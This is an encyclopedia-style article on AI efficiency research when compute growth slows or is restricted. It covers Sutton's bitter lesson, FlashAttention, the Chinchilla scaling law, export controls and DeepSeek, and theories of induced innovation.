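# Efficiency research in AI when compute growth slows or is restricted

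## The bitter lesson and its assumption that compute keeps growing

Efficiency research in artificial intelligence (AI) is work on reaching the same capability with less computing power, memory, communication or data. Researchers measure computing power, or "compute", either as a number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) or as the number of FLOP per second that chips can perform. The compute behind leading AI systems has grown very fast since about 2012. In that time, much of the field came to prefer general methods that improve as compute grows, and to look down on clever engineering for a fixed budget. Researchers disagree about how sound that preference remains when the growth slows, or when laws, supply limits, or a lack of electricity or money stop it. The disagreement affects what laboratories should work on and what governments can expect when they restrict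 chip sales.

### Sutton's argument

The best-known statement of the preference is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error). Sutton reviewed 70 years of research and concluded that general methods that exploit computation are the most effective in the end, "by a large margin". One of his examples is the chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It relied on massive, deep search through possible moves, to the dismay of researchers who had spent their careers encoding human understanding of the game. Search succeeded in Go some 20 years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical methods that did far more computation beat methods built on knowledge of words, phonemes and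 the vocal tract. Computer vision researchers once looked for edges and other hand-chosen features, but modern networks keep only convolution (one small filter that slides across the whole image) and a few invariances.

Sutton finds the same pattern in all of this. Researchers build what they know into a system, which helps for a while, but then progress stalls. The breakthrough comes from people who instead scale up search and learning.

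Sutton says the "ultimate reason" for the bitter lesson is a generalized Moore's law, the continued exponential fall in the cost of a unit of computation. Building in human knowledge is a good way to improve results on today's machines, but over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and general methods overtake those built on human knowledge. Time spent on one approach is also time not spent on the other, and designs full of human knowledge tend to become too complicated to benefit from the added computation.

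Sutton notes in a parenthesis that if the available computation were constant, human knowledge "would be one of the only ways to improve performance". His lesson therefore depends on compute growing, and the rate of growth matters too. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that the compute budgets of AI systems have doubled about every six months in the deep learning era, compared with every two years under Moore's law. A thousandfold increase takes five years at the faster rate and twenty at the slower one. Sutton's general method would still win at the slower rate, but a researcher might wait half a career for it. The difference between the rates also suggests that falling prices supplied only part of the growth and higher spending much of the rest. Spending can stop growing even while prices continue to fall.

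One argument in "The Bitter Lesson" does not depend on compute growth. Sutton argues that the contents of minds are too complex for anyone to write down, so systems must discover them for themselves. If he is right, building in human knowledge would still not be a good long-term strategy if compute stopped growing. Progress would still plateau, as he describes, and researchers would not have faster machines to help them get past it.

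### Two contrasts

Sutton praises general methods in his opening sentence without naming the alternative. Cook remarks in *Rich Sutton's bitter lesson of AI* that one has to read further to learn "compared to what". The answer is human knowledge of the task. Debates about efficiency often switch, without saying so, to comparing more compute with better use of the same compute. A method's place in one comparison doesn't determine its place in the other. Sutton's first example, the 1997 chess program, ran on special hardware and software, so the winning side already included skilled engineering for a particular machine.

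A more recent case separates the two comparisons clearly. Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks built around attention, a step that compares every token (a word or piece of a word) with every other. For a text of N tokens, attention produces an N-by-N table of scores. The standard routine writes this table to the graphics chip's main memory, reads it back to turn the scores into weights, then writes the weights out and reads them again. Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) argued in *FlashAttention* that the chip spends most of its time moving this data rather than doing arithmetic. On the Nvidia A100 they used, the main memory transfers at most 2 terabytes a second, while the small memory beside the processors transfers about 19.

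FlashAttention loads the inputs in blocks that fit into the small, fast memory and does all the arithmetic on a block there. It keeps a running maximum and a running sum, so the attention weights are exact after the last block. The backward pass in training needs the attention scores again, and FlashAttention recomputes them instead of storing them. On a version of the language model GPT-2, this raised arithmetic from 66.6 to 75.2 billion operations but cut memory traffic from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds.

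FlashAttention is a clever piece of engineering into which Dao and colleagues built knowledge of the chip, but none of language. It computes the same function as the routine it replaces, whatever data the transformer reads. By Sutton's contrast, it therefore belongs with the general methods, and it helps them scale by letting researchers train on longer texts. By the other contrast, between adding hardware and using the same hardware better, it is purely the second.

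Tailoring attention routines to a chip has limits. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, points out that the arithmetic still grows with the square of the text's length, so FlashAttention speeds up attention without changing how it scales. Knowledge of a chip also goes out of date. Nvidia's Blackwell generation roughly doubled the speed of matrix multiplication but did not speed up the unit that computes exponentials. In *FlashAttention-4*, Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues therefore had to redesign the routine around the new bottleneck, partly by computing exponentials in software on other parts of the chip. They reached 71% of the chip's theoretical peak.

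The value of an efficiency gain also depends on whether compute is measured in operations or in chip time. The original FlashAttention uses about 13% more operations than standard attention but runs almost six times as fast. It would be very useful to a laboratory short of chips, but would not help one under a legal cap on the number of operations.

### Measuring efficiency

To compare better methods with more compute, researchers need a common scale, and they take it from scaling laws. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates a model's performance to the resources spent on it. The most widely used one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 language models of different sizes. Researchers call it the Chinchilla law, after the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test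 it:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The loss L measures how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never wholly predictable. A/N^α is the added loss from the network's finite size, and B/D^β is the added loss from training on a finite amount of text. A, B, α and β are fitted constants. Training compute C is roughly 6ND, so under a fixed compute budget, a larger model must train on fewer tokens.

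The first published constants were wrong because the fitting program stopped too early. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published plot and found E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. With these values, the best use of a training budget is about 20 tokens per parameter. Returns also diminish steeply, since ten times the compute, optimally divided between parameters and tokens, removes only about a third of the loss above E.

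A better method can improve a model as much as extra compute would. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call the size of this improvement the compute-equivalent gain. To calculate it, researchers train two models with the same compute C, one by the old method and one by the new, and measure the performance of both. They then estimate the compute C′ that the old method would need to match the new method's model. The gain is C′/C, so it is 5 if the old method would need five times the compute.

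Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Its successor, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, with about the same compute. With the corrected constants, the Chinchilla law predicts a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. The older recipe made models 5.5 times larger and gave them only 1.8 times more data for each tenfold increase in compute, so reaching a loss of 1.97 that way would have taken about three times Gopher's compute. Chinchilla used slightly more compute than Gopher, so the efficiency gain is about 2.6 times. Ho and colleagues estimate that the same change reduced the compute needed by a factor of two to four for the largest models of their day. The 2.6 figure depends on the Chinchilla law, which *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports becomes less accurate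 as models grow beyond those used to fit it.

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP with a gain of 2.6 counts as 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of the older method. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that, for language models from 2014 to 2023, better methods had the same effect as about 22,000 times more compute. Physical compute grew about a millionfold, so effective compute grew about 22 billionfold. They warn that the 22,000 figure is extrapolated from a trend and that their data do not directly show a gain of that size.

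The measure multiplies the two factors, which assumes that a gain is the same at every scale. This is false for some important methods. A gain can also be limited to certain tasks. Davidson and colleagues note that teaching a model to use a calculator may improve its arithmetic score as much as a large increase in compute would, but do nothing for other tasks, whereas extra training compute tends to help with tasks of all kinds.

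### Kinds of compute limit

"Limited compute" covers several situations, and evidence from one may not carry over to another. Slower growth lengthens the wait for a bigger machine, and a fixed cap ends it. Suppose that methods improve threefold in a year. If physical compute grows fourfold in that year, effective compute grows twelvefold. Under a cap it grows threefold, and all of it comes from research. (This supposes that the threefold improvement would survive the cap, which is one of the main points in dispute.)

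A limit on compute may also bind only some developers, as US export controls on chips do, or bind all of them. The Chinese company DeepSeek says it trained its V3 model on Nvidia's H800, a chip that complied with the first version of the controls. According to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), earlier and tighter controls would have left it with the H20, whose computational performance is 6.7 times worse than that of the restricted H100. A developer that is restricted when its rivals are not falls behind them, but it can still read their papers and train on the outputs of their stronger models, which is called distillation. If a limit bound every developer equally, none would fall behind for lack of chips, but there would also be no leader to learn from.

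Finally, developers use compute to test ideas, train the final model, and serve it to users. Headline figures tend to leave out the compute used for experiments. Gregory Allen testified to Congress that the widely cited $5.576 million cost of DeepSeek-V3 covered only the last successful training run and none of the hundreds of experiments before it.

Developers can trade compute used for training against compute used to run the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is best only for training loss on a fixed training budget. Many developers train a small model on far more data than that, because a small model takes less compute to run. Developers can also use more compute to run a model instead of training it further. In one technique from the survey by Davidson and colleagues, a model writes 100 answers to a mathematics problem and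 a second model picks the best. On one test, this improved results as much as increasing training compute more than 26 times, but each answer took about 200 times as much compute to produce. A developer short of training compute might use this technique, but only if it had enough chips to serve its users.

### What one more unit of research is worth

The returns to efficiency research are the value of one more unit of such work, such as another year of a researcher's time. Past success does not establish how large these returns are, because a field may owe half its progress to better methods and still gain little from hiring another researcher.

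The returns to efficiency research depend on how much efficiency the extra work produces and how much each improvement is worth. In its Gradient Updates newsletter, the research organization Epoch AI describes a common measure of the first, in which returns are 1 if doubling all the research effort ever spent also doubles compute efficiency, and 2 if it quadruples efficiency. The value of an improvement depends on how soon more compute would have brought the same gain. A method that halves the compute needed saves six months of waiting if compute budgets double every six months, and two years if they double every two years. A slowdown in compute growth therefore makes each discovery more valuable, but it may also make discoveries rarer, since researchers have less compute to find them with.

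Three views differ largely in how they weigh these effects. The first is that compute is still decisive. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued after DeepSeek's success that a developer with more chips can run more experiments, generate more data and deploy its best models more widely. The second is that scarcity makes efficiency research more productive by pushing developers toward savings they would otherwise neglect. An opinion article in The Wire China attributes this claim to critics of export controls and rejects it. The third is that efficiency gains themselves need growing compute. Epoch AI notes that many ideas that look good in small tests fail in large ones, and others prove useful only at larger scales.

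## The view that compute still decides

People who think compute still decides who leads in AI accept that methods improve quickly. They argue that good methods spread, and once everyone has them, the developer with the most chips leads again. The best-known statements of this view date from January 2025, after DeepSeek's cheap and capable models persuaded many people that chips mattered less than they had thought.

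### Access and performance

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, write a model's performance as p = f(i), where i is the developer's spending on training compute and f converts spending into performance. Over time f rises, because chips deliver more operations per dollar and better algorithms get more out of each operation. An existing level of performance becomes cheaper to reach, so more developers can reach it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Each developer can also reach a higher level for the same money, which they call the performance effect. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. By 2021 a hobbyist could afford to train that classifier, and a laboratory spending $1,000 could train a better one.

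If every developer has the same efficiency f, the one that spends the most always has the best model, however fast f rises. Much of the argument depends on the assumption of equal access to improvements.

Heim and Huang applied the model to DeepSeek in January 2025. They say algorithms have always become more efficient over time, so it was no surprise that DeepSeek trained V3 with less compute than others had used. The same efficiency gains will probably let companies with larger clusters build stronger systems. Heim and Huang were glad that DeepSeek had trained V3 on 2,000 H800 chips rather than 200,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s.

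They also point to compute outside the final training run. AI companies typically use 60 to 80% of their compute to serve users, and the outputs of deployed models can become training data for the next ones. A developer may also need many chips to discover methods that use fewer. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes research that gives this some support, finding that the largest past algorithmic advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. The evidence for DeepSeek is weaker. Heim and Huang cite reports of a cluster of 50,000 H800s, but a July 2026 Dinheiro Vivo article, *DeepSeek diz que computação é maior desvantagem da China face aos EUA*, gives the company's own figure as the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips. If the lower number is closer to the truth, DeepSeek found its methods with fewer chips than Heim and Huang supposed.

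In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published the same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar case with illustrative numbers. In his example, a $10 million model solves 40% of important coding tasks and a $100 million model solves 60%. A method that doubles efficiency cuts those prices to $5 million and $50 million. On that scale, a company that still spends $100 million gets to about 66%. Amodei guesses that such improvements, together with better hardware, now add up to about fourfold a year. DeepSeek-V3 came out roughly a year after the American models he compares it with were developed, and he puts it about a factor of two behind them. He calculates that such a model should cost about eight times less to train, so DeepSeek was at best on trend.

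This calculation uses a guessed rate, and Amodei gives only a rough training cost for his own company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a few tens of millions of dollars. He also runs a competitor of DeepSeek and was arguing for tighter export controls. The other statements are not independent of one another, because Heim is an author of the 2023 paper, the essay with Huang and the article in The Wire China.

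### Two laboratories

Suppose laboratory A has 1 unit of compute and laboratory B has 10. A finds a method with a compute-equivalent gain of 5 and publishes it, and B adopts it a few months later. The table shows each laboratory's effective compute and the corrected Chinchilla law's prediction of its loss above E, the part that more compute could remove. The losses are scaled so that A's starting value is 100.

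| Stage | A's effective compute | B's effective compute | B's lead | A's loss above E | B's loss above E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before A's discovery | 1 | 10 | 10× | 100 | 66 |
| Only A has the method | 5 | 10 | 2× | 75 | 66 |
| Both have the method | 5 | 50 | 10× | 75 | 50 |

A never takes the lead. Its discovery narrows B's advantage from tenfold to twofold for a few months, and then the advantage returns. A can still train models that would once have taken five times its chips. In the loss columns, A also ends somewhat closer to B, with the gap falling from 34 points to 25, because returns to compute diminish. But B may gain more than fivefold from the method, since MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that the savings from some innovations grow with training compute.

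Suppose A tries to overcome B's tenfold advantage in chips by discovering methods faster than B copies them. If A improves its methods fourfold a year, the rate Amodei guesses for the field, and B copies everything six months late, A has a steady twofold advantage in methods, and B is still five times ahead overall. To draw level, A would have to keep B about 20 months behind, and B would have to discover nothing by itself in that time.

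### What DeepSeek's founder says about chips

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, agrees with much of this. In a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he said "Money has never been the problem for us" and named the bans on shipments of advanced chips as the problem. He also estimated that the best Chinese laboratories needed four times as much compute as the best foreign ones for the same result. He attributed a factor of two to model structure and training methods, and another factor of two to less efficient use of data. Heim and Huang present this as a fourfold disadvantage in compute, but Liang was talking about worse methods. He said DeepSeek was trying to close this gap, which it could hope to do through research.

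Liang spoke at greater length to investors in May 2026, and a transcript leaked in July. An institution that invested in DeepSeek confirmed the transcript's contents to 李 and 温 (2026), in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么*, a report for China's National Business Daily. Bloomberg had not verified it, according to Fortune (2026). In the transcript, Liang attributes all the differences he sees between Chinese and American developers, including those in talent and model quality, to computing resources. He says that the world's largest model uses about 800 billion parameters at each step, while the largest Chinese models use only tens of billions. Training a model that uses 800 billion would, he says, take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's 950s, not counting chips for research. Money had also become a problem by 2026, since by his account DeepSeek could not afford this even if it spent the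 whole 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion) from its funding round.

Liang had reason to stress what money can buy when he spoke to investors, but he had also complained about chips in 2024, when he had no plans to raise money. Some of his other remarks fit less well with the view that compute still decides. In the translation published as The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, he tells the investors that exploratory research needs ideas and very few chips. He also says that DeepSeek lags in high-quality labelled data, and that neither money nor chips determine how fast it can catch up there.

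### Cheaper training and total spending

Developers may buy more chips when training becomes cheaper. Economists call this the Jevons effect, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. Whether developers buy more chips depends on how strongly their demand for compute responds to its price. Suppose a new method makes effective compute four times cheaper. If developers then use eight times as much of it, they need twice as many chips, but if they use only twice as much, they need half as many.

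Amodei expects the strong response in training. He argues that more intelligent models are so valuable that companies put any savings into making smarter ones, and spending keeps rising. Liang describes the same motive at DeepSeek, which can't easily buy more chips but can train larger models as its costs fall. However, he describes the weak response in serving users. He says everyone can already afford DeepSeek's models, so further price cuts would add little or no demand, and even doubling the price would make little difference to use. The Jevons effect may therefore apply to training but not to the sale of current models.

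The longer history of computing is also mixed. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute not less* cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that the cost of computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers rose from a negligible share of the economy in 1959 to about 1% by 2000, but the trend did not continue.

Spending has risen since January 2025, as Amodei said it would. Even DeepSeek, the usual example of cheap training, dropped its policy of refusing outside capital and raised $7 billion. An investor at the May 2026 meeting suggested that the global leaders might each be investing on the scale of $100 billion. The increase rules out the idea that DeepSeek's methods would make the industry's budgets collapse. It is weaker evidence for the Jevons effect, which requires that developers spend more than they would have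 without the efficiency gains. They may have raised their budgets simply because AI had become more useful, or because their rivals were raising theirs.

### Objections and replies

The two-laboratory example assumes that B can copy A's method. If A publishes nothing, B's lead might stay at twofold. Liang said in a 2024 interview that there are "no secrets in technology", although replication takes time and money, and that a closed-source developer has only a temporary advantage. Amodei thinks American companies will reach the same savings through their own work. Secrecy can also favor the larger laboratory. Pilz and colleagues note that large investors in compute often employ many talented researchers and may keep their advances to themselves. DeepSeek publishes its methods, while Heim and Huang point out that the leading American companies keep their best capabilities private. So laboratories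 probably don't have equal access to each other's methods, but in this case the inequality hurts the one with fewer chips.

A second objection is that B's extra compute may help little on the tasks that matter. Pilz and colleagues agree that this is true of tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a developer with ten times the compute gains almost nothing there and smaller developers catch up. Liang makes a similar point about business customers: he expects demand rather than compute to limit sales of the current generation of AI. He thinks Chinese models may end up cheaper than American ones and similar in quality, as has happened with many other goods.

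Defenders of the view can reply that better models open up new tasks, and that nobody has yet found the limit of language models in general. Liang told the investors that he saw no limit, at China's level or America's. Pilz and colleagues add that where AI systems compete directly, as in trading or law, a small advantage may bring most of the reward. These replies are convincing for research at the frontier but less so for ordinary commercial use, where a customer may be content with a cheaper model.

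How long a compute advantage lasts depends on how quickly others can catch up. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the training compute needed to reach an existing level of capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, compared with the usual estimate of threefold. At threefold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would match the leader's present model in about 25 months. At 16-fold it would take 10 months, and at 60-fold less than 7. The leader will have advanced by then, but the delay still matters to a government that wants to keep a particular capability from a rival. The high rates include improvements made after the main training run. Part of the fall may also come from distilling the leader's models, so these rates may not last without a leader.

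A rival might also steal the finished model instead of training its own. A commenter on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a LessWrong forum discussion, expects China to do this almost immediately with the first models that surpass nearly all humans. Even then, according to the discussion, China would probably lack the chips to run the stolen model on a competitive scale.

### A laboratory cut off from new chips

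On this view, a laboratory that loses access to new chips keeps improving, and little seems to change at first because its existing data centers still work. Heim and Huang expect the damage to appear when those data centers need upgrading or expanding, and to fall on a country's whole AI industry more than on any single training run. Developers would serve fewer users, generate less synthetic training data and grow more slowly.

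Suppose laboratory A's compute stays at 1 unit while laboratory B's grows fourfold a year from 10 units, and both improve their methods threefold a year. After two years A's effective compute is nine times what it was, but A has gone from about 11 months behind B to just over two years behind. The gap after two years would be the same if B's compute had stopped growing when A's did, because A would still be catching up to levels that B had reached before then. In that case the gap would stop widening after about 25 months, the time better methods take to make up a factor of ten, whereas it keeps widening if B's compute keeps growing.

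Liang hopes for the opposite. According to Dinheiro Vivo, DeepSeek estimates that it is 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies, with about a twentieth of their compute, and wants to narrow the gap to between three and six months despite the restrictions. If it managed this while the leaders' compute kept growing, that would cast serious doubt on the view that compute still decides, unless DeepSeek had obtained restricted chips anyway or distilled the leaders' models. The first exception is a real possibility, since Liang reportedly told the investors that DeepSeek can "acquire some noncompliant chips", as ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* recounts.

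## The view that scarce compute makes efficiency research pay more

A laboratory that can't buy more chips can still raise its effective compute by finding better methods. When compute grows quickly, the laboratory can ignore an inefficiency because it will soon have enough chips to make up for it, but when growth slows, the same inefficiency limits its work for years. People who hold this view therefore expect scarcity to make efficiency research more valuable and developers to do more of it.

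### How long a gain would otherwise take

The simplest version of the argument values a better method by the wait for more compute that it saves. If compute grows by a factor g each year and the method has a compute-equivalent gain of G, the wait in years is

T = ln G / ln g

If frontier training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, a twofold efficiency gain equals 0.693 / 1.411 = 0.49 years of compute growth, or about 6 months. If compute grows 1.3-fold a year, the same gain equals 0.693 / 0.262 = 2.64 years, or about 32 months. The first rate is near the bottom of the four- to fivefold range in Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* (2024). The second is roughly how fast compute would grow if developers kept their spending flat and gained only from improvements in chip performance per dollar. Rahman (2024) estimated that improvement at about 30% a year in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around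 30% Each Year*.

Newer estimates of both rates are higher. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and its *Chip performance per dollar* estimates that the average dollar bought 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025. The table gives the wait at each rate for three sizes of gain. Amodei, quoted by Epoch AI, says that frontier companies often find gains of about 1.2-fold, sometimes twofold, and once in a while tenfold.

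| Growth of compute | 1.2-fold gain | Twofold gain | Tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× a year | 1.4 months | 5 months | 17 months |
| 4.1× a year | 1.6 months | 6 months | 20 months |
| 1.49× a year | 5.5 months | 21 months | 69 months |
| 1.3× a year | 8 months | 32 months | 105 months |

The column for small gains matters most for what researchers would do. Suppose a team needs 1.2 times its current compute to train a model, and could find a 1.2-fold saving in four months. If its compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the team should wait, since the extra compute will arrive in under two months. If its compute grows 1.3-fold a year, the team can train the model about four months sooner by doing the research than by waiting. A slowdown therefore makes it worth looking for small gains, which are the most common kind.

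Slow compute growth raises the return to efficiency research only relative to waiting, because waiting has become worse. On the corrected Chinchilla law, doubling effective compute removes about 12% of the loss above E whether compute grows quickly or slowly. The savings in money can even be smaller when growth is slow. A twofold gain halves the compute bill for a given result, which saves more for a developer whose budget has kept growing than for one whose budget has stalled.

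The slower rate is also uncertain. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over. A developer with a flat budget would wait about 12 years to buy twice as much compute at the first rate, and about one year at the second. A commenter on Vladimir Nesov's LessWrong post *Slowdown After 2028* argues that if spending on chips stopped growing, chipmakers' research budgets would too, and hardware might almost stop improving. Nesov replies that the historical trend in price-performance seems to be continuing, and that people have always found it hard to predict what would sustain it. If the commenter is right, the wait for a doubling could be much longer than 32 months.

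### Induced innovation

The economist John Hicks argued in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that when one input becomes expensive compared with others, inventors look for ways to use less of it. He was thinking of high wages and labor-saving machines. Applied to AI, this theory of induced innovation predicts that developers short of chips will turn to methods that save compute.

The economist W. E. G. Salter objected in 1960 that a firm wants to cut its total costs, whichever input the savings come from. Even a firm that pays high wages gains as much from saving a dollar on electricity as from saving a dollar on labor. The usual answer is that a 10% saving on an input is worth more when that input is a larger share of costs. The theory then works if scarcity raises the input's share, which it doesn't always do.

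Daron Acemoglu worked out when it does in *Directed Technical Change* (2002). In his model, two forces pull research in opposite directions. Scarcity raises the price of whatever the scarce input produces, which rewards inventions that make the input more productive. But scarcity also shrinks the market for those inventions, because there is less of the input to use them with. The balance depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily producers can replace one input with another. For compute C and human labor H, the return to compute-saving research relative to labor-saving research varies in proportion to

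(C/H)^((σ − 1)/σ)

If σ is 0.5, the exponent is −1, so halving the supply of compute doubles the relative return to saving it. If σ is 2, the exponent is 0.5, and halving the supply cuts that return by about 30%. If σ is 1, scarcity does not change the return. Hicks's prediction therefore holds when people are a poor substitute for chips. This seems likely when training a large model, because hiring more engineers does not replace the computation. It is less certain over longer periods, since Sutton thought that researchers with constant compute would resort to building human knowledge into their systems.

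The formula compares two directions for research but doesn't show whether scarcity produces more research in total. In *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (2010), Acemoglu found that scarcity encourages innovation if better technology lowers the value of one more unit of the scarce input, and discourages it if better technology raises that value. For methods that multiply compute, the question is whether doubling efficiency is worth more to a developer with few chips than to one with many.

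The same condition decides whether cheaper training leads developers to buy fewer chips. The argument from scarcity is therefore strongest where the Jevons effect fails, but Amodei expects the effect to be powerful in frontier training. Epoch AI says the outcome depends on how mature the technology is. If demand for computing hardware levels off, as it did for smartphones and personal computers and might for AI, efficiency would replace chips. If more compute keeps opening up new economic uses, efficiency will make each chip more valuable.

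For the theory to hold, developers must also expect the shortage to outlast the research, and expect to gain more from their own discoveries than from copying other people's. They need enough compute to find better methods, and how much they need depends on how much they can learn from small experiments. A developer barred from buying chips may have money left over to hire researchers, which supports the theory.

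### Small models that beat larger ones

Scarce compute can induce innovation only if there are ways to save compute for researchers to find. The computer scientist Sara Hooker has collected evidence that there are many. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she criticizes laws that single out AI models by their training compute, such as the European Union's, which sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A fixed threshold makes sense only if a given amount of compute keeps producing about the same capability, and she argues that it doesn't.

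Hooker's best-known examples compare models by their number of parameters. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. To show that these cases are typical, she plotted two years of submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. She counted the models with more than 13 billion parameters that scored below the best smaller model, and found that the number grew over time.

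Hooker attributes the trend partly to better data. Developers who remove duplicates and poor text from a training set can train on less data, or get the same result from a smaller network. She also credits better training methods, and argues that such advances determine how much performance a unit of compute yields. According to a summary by the education site DAIR.AI, her later essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* lists several techniques that add little training compute, including training a model to follow instructions, having it reason in steps before answering, letting it look up documents, and distillation.

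Some of these techniques move the need for compute elsewhere. A model that reasons in steps uses more compute for each answer, and distillation requires a stronger model that someone has already trained. Parameter count is also a poor measure of training compute, which is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon 180B was trained on 3.5 trillion. Llama-3 8B therefore took about a fifth of Falcon's training compute with less than a twentieth of its parameters, which is still a large saving.

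A more basic objection is that Hooker compares models from different years. BLOOM came out in 2022 and Aya 23 in 2024, and in between the field learned to choose data and train models better. The comparison shows progress over time, but not that scale is useless, since a larger model built with the 2024 methods might have done better still. Evidence from Llama 3 suggests this, as Meta released the 70-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter versions together and trained them by similar methods, and the larger one does better on standard tests. The leaderboard plot has the same weakness, because the best small model's score rises each month while the older large models' scores stay the same.

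Hooker grants that scaling has brought reliable gains but argues that its returns have become unpredictable. Her evidence establishes that better methods could replace a great deal of compute, which partly supports the view that scarcity makes efficiency research more valuable. However, researchers found those methods while compute was growing fast, many of them at companies with plenty of chips, so the examples don't show that scarcity would have produced more such methods.

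Hooker has a commercial interest in the question because she co-founded Adaption Labs, a company built on the idea that scaling language models has become inefficient (TechCrunch, *Why Cohere’s ex-AI research lead is betting against the scaling race*). The largest buyers of chips, however, were investing in scale. Dubach (2026), in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, remarks that Hooker's later essay appeared just as the big cloud companies were committing another $500 billion to computing infrastructure.

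### When small-budget developers catch up

A fairer comparison than Hooker's would be between developers with different budgets in the same year. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) make this comparison in theory in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*. One developer spends the same amount on training compute every year, while a frontier developer raises its spending exponentially. Both benefit from the same improvements in chips and methods, so the effective compute of both grows, but the frontier developer's grows faster. Fogelson and colleagues ask whether the difference in performance eventually shrinks to zero.

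They prove that the gap closes whenever the measure of performance has an upper bound. A test score can't exceed 100%, for example, so the frontier developer runs out of room to improve and the other catches up. On an unbounded measure, assuming growth is reasonably smooth, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than log log C, where C is effective compute. Log log C grows so slowly that raising C from 10¹² to 10²⁴ FLOP adds only 0.69 to it. Most unbounded measures in use grow faster than that, and on those the frontier developer keeps a lead forever.

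The two kinds of measure can describe the same models. Fogelson and colleagues consider a task of n independent steps, each with a small chance ε of error. The longest task that a model completes half the time has about 0.69/ε steps, so halving the error rate doubles that length. As the error rate approaches zero, task length grows without limit.

Suppose two developers start with equal effective compute. Shared progress multiplies the fixed-budget developer's effective compute by 4 each year, and higher spending raises the frontier developer's growth to 16-fold. If errors fall with effective compute as the loss above E does in the corrected Chinchilla law, the error rates are as follows, with the starting rate set at 100.

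| Year | Error rate, fixed budget | Error rate, frontier | Gap | Task length, fixed budget | Task length, frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 3 | 47.6 | 22.7 | 24.9 | 2.1 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 5 | 29.0 | 8.4 | 20.6 | 3.4 hours | 12 hours |
| 10 | 8.4 | 0.7 | 7.7 | 12 hours | 141 hours |

The fixed-budget developer falls behind for about three years and then catches up when the gap is measured by errors, but it keeps falling behind when the gap is measured by task length. Which measure is right depends on what users want. An engineer who checks a program's work every few hours cares about errors within that interval and will eventually see little difference between the two models. An engineer who wants to hand over the longest possible job will always prefer the frontier model. Chess is an example of the first case. Engines may still be improving,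 but a cheap smartphone can defeat a world champion, so anyone who only wants to beat humans has no use for a larger computer.

Whether Acemoglu's condition holds depends on the same distinction. In year 3, a further doubling of efficiency would cut the fixed-budget developer's error rate by 5.5 points and the frontier developer's by 2.6. It would add 17 minutes to the fixed-budget developer's task length and 35 minutes to the frontier developer's. Scarcity therefore raises the value of an efficiency gain if value is measured by the drop in error rate, but lowers it if value is measured by the increase in task length.

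The model assumes that all developers share in progress. Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that frontier companies may keep methods secret, which would slow the catching up but not prevent it unless shared progress stopped entirely. In a contest where the best model takes the whole prize, a developer that is only slightly behind still loses. They conclude that export controls can hold a rival back permanently only in capabilities with no effective ceiling, and can only delay it in others. The model also assumes that a developer with a small budget gets better methods without doing any research. The result therefore supports the claim that efficiency is valuable to developers with little compute more than the claim that they should be the ones to produce it.

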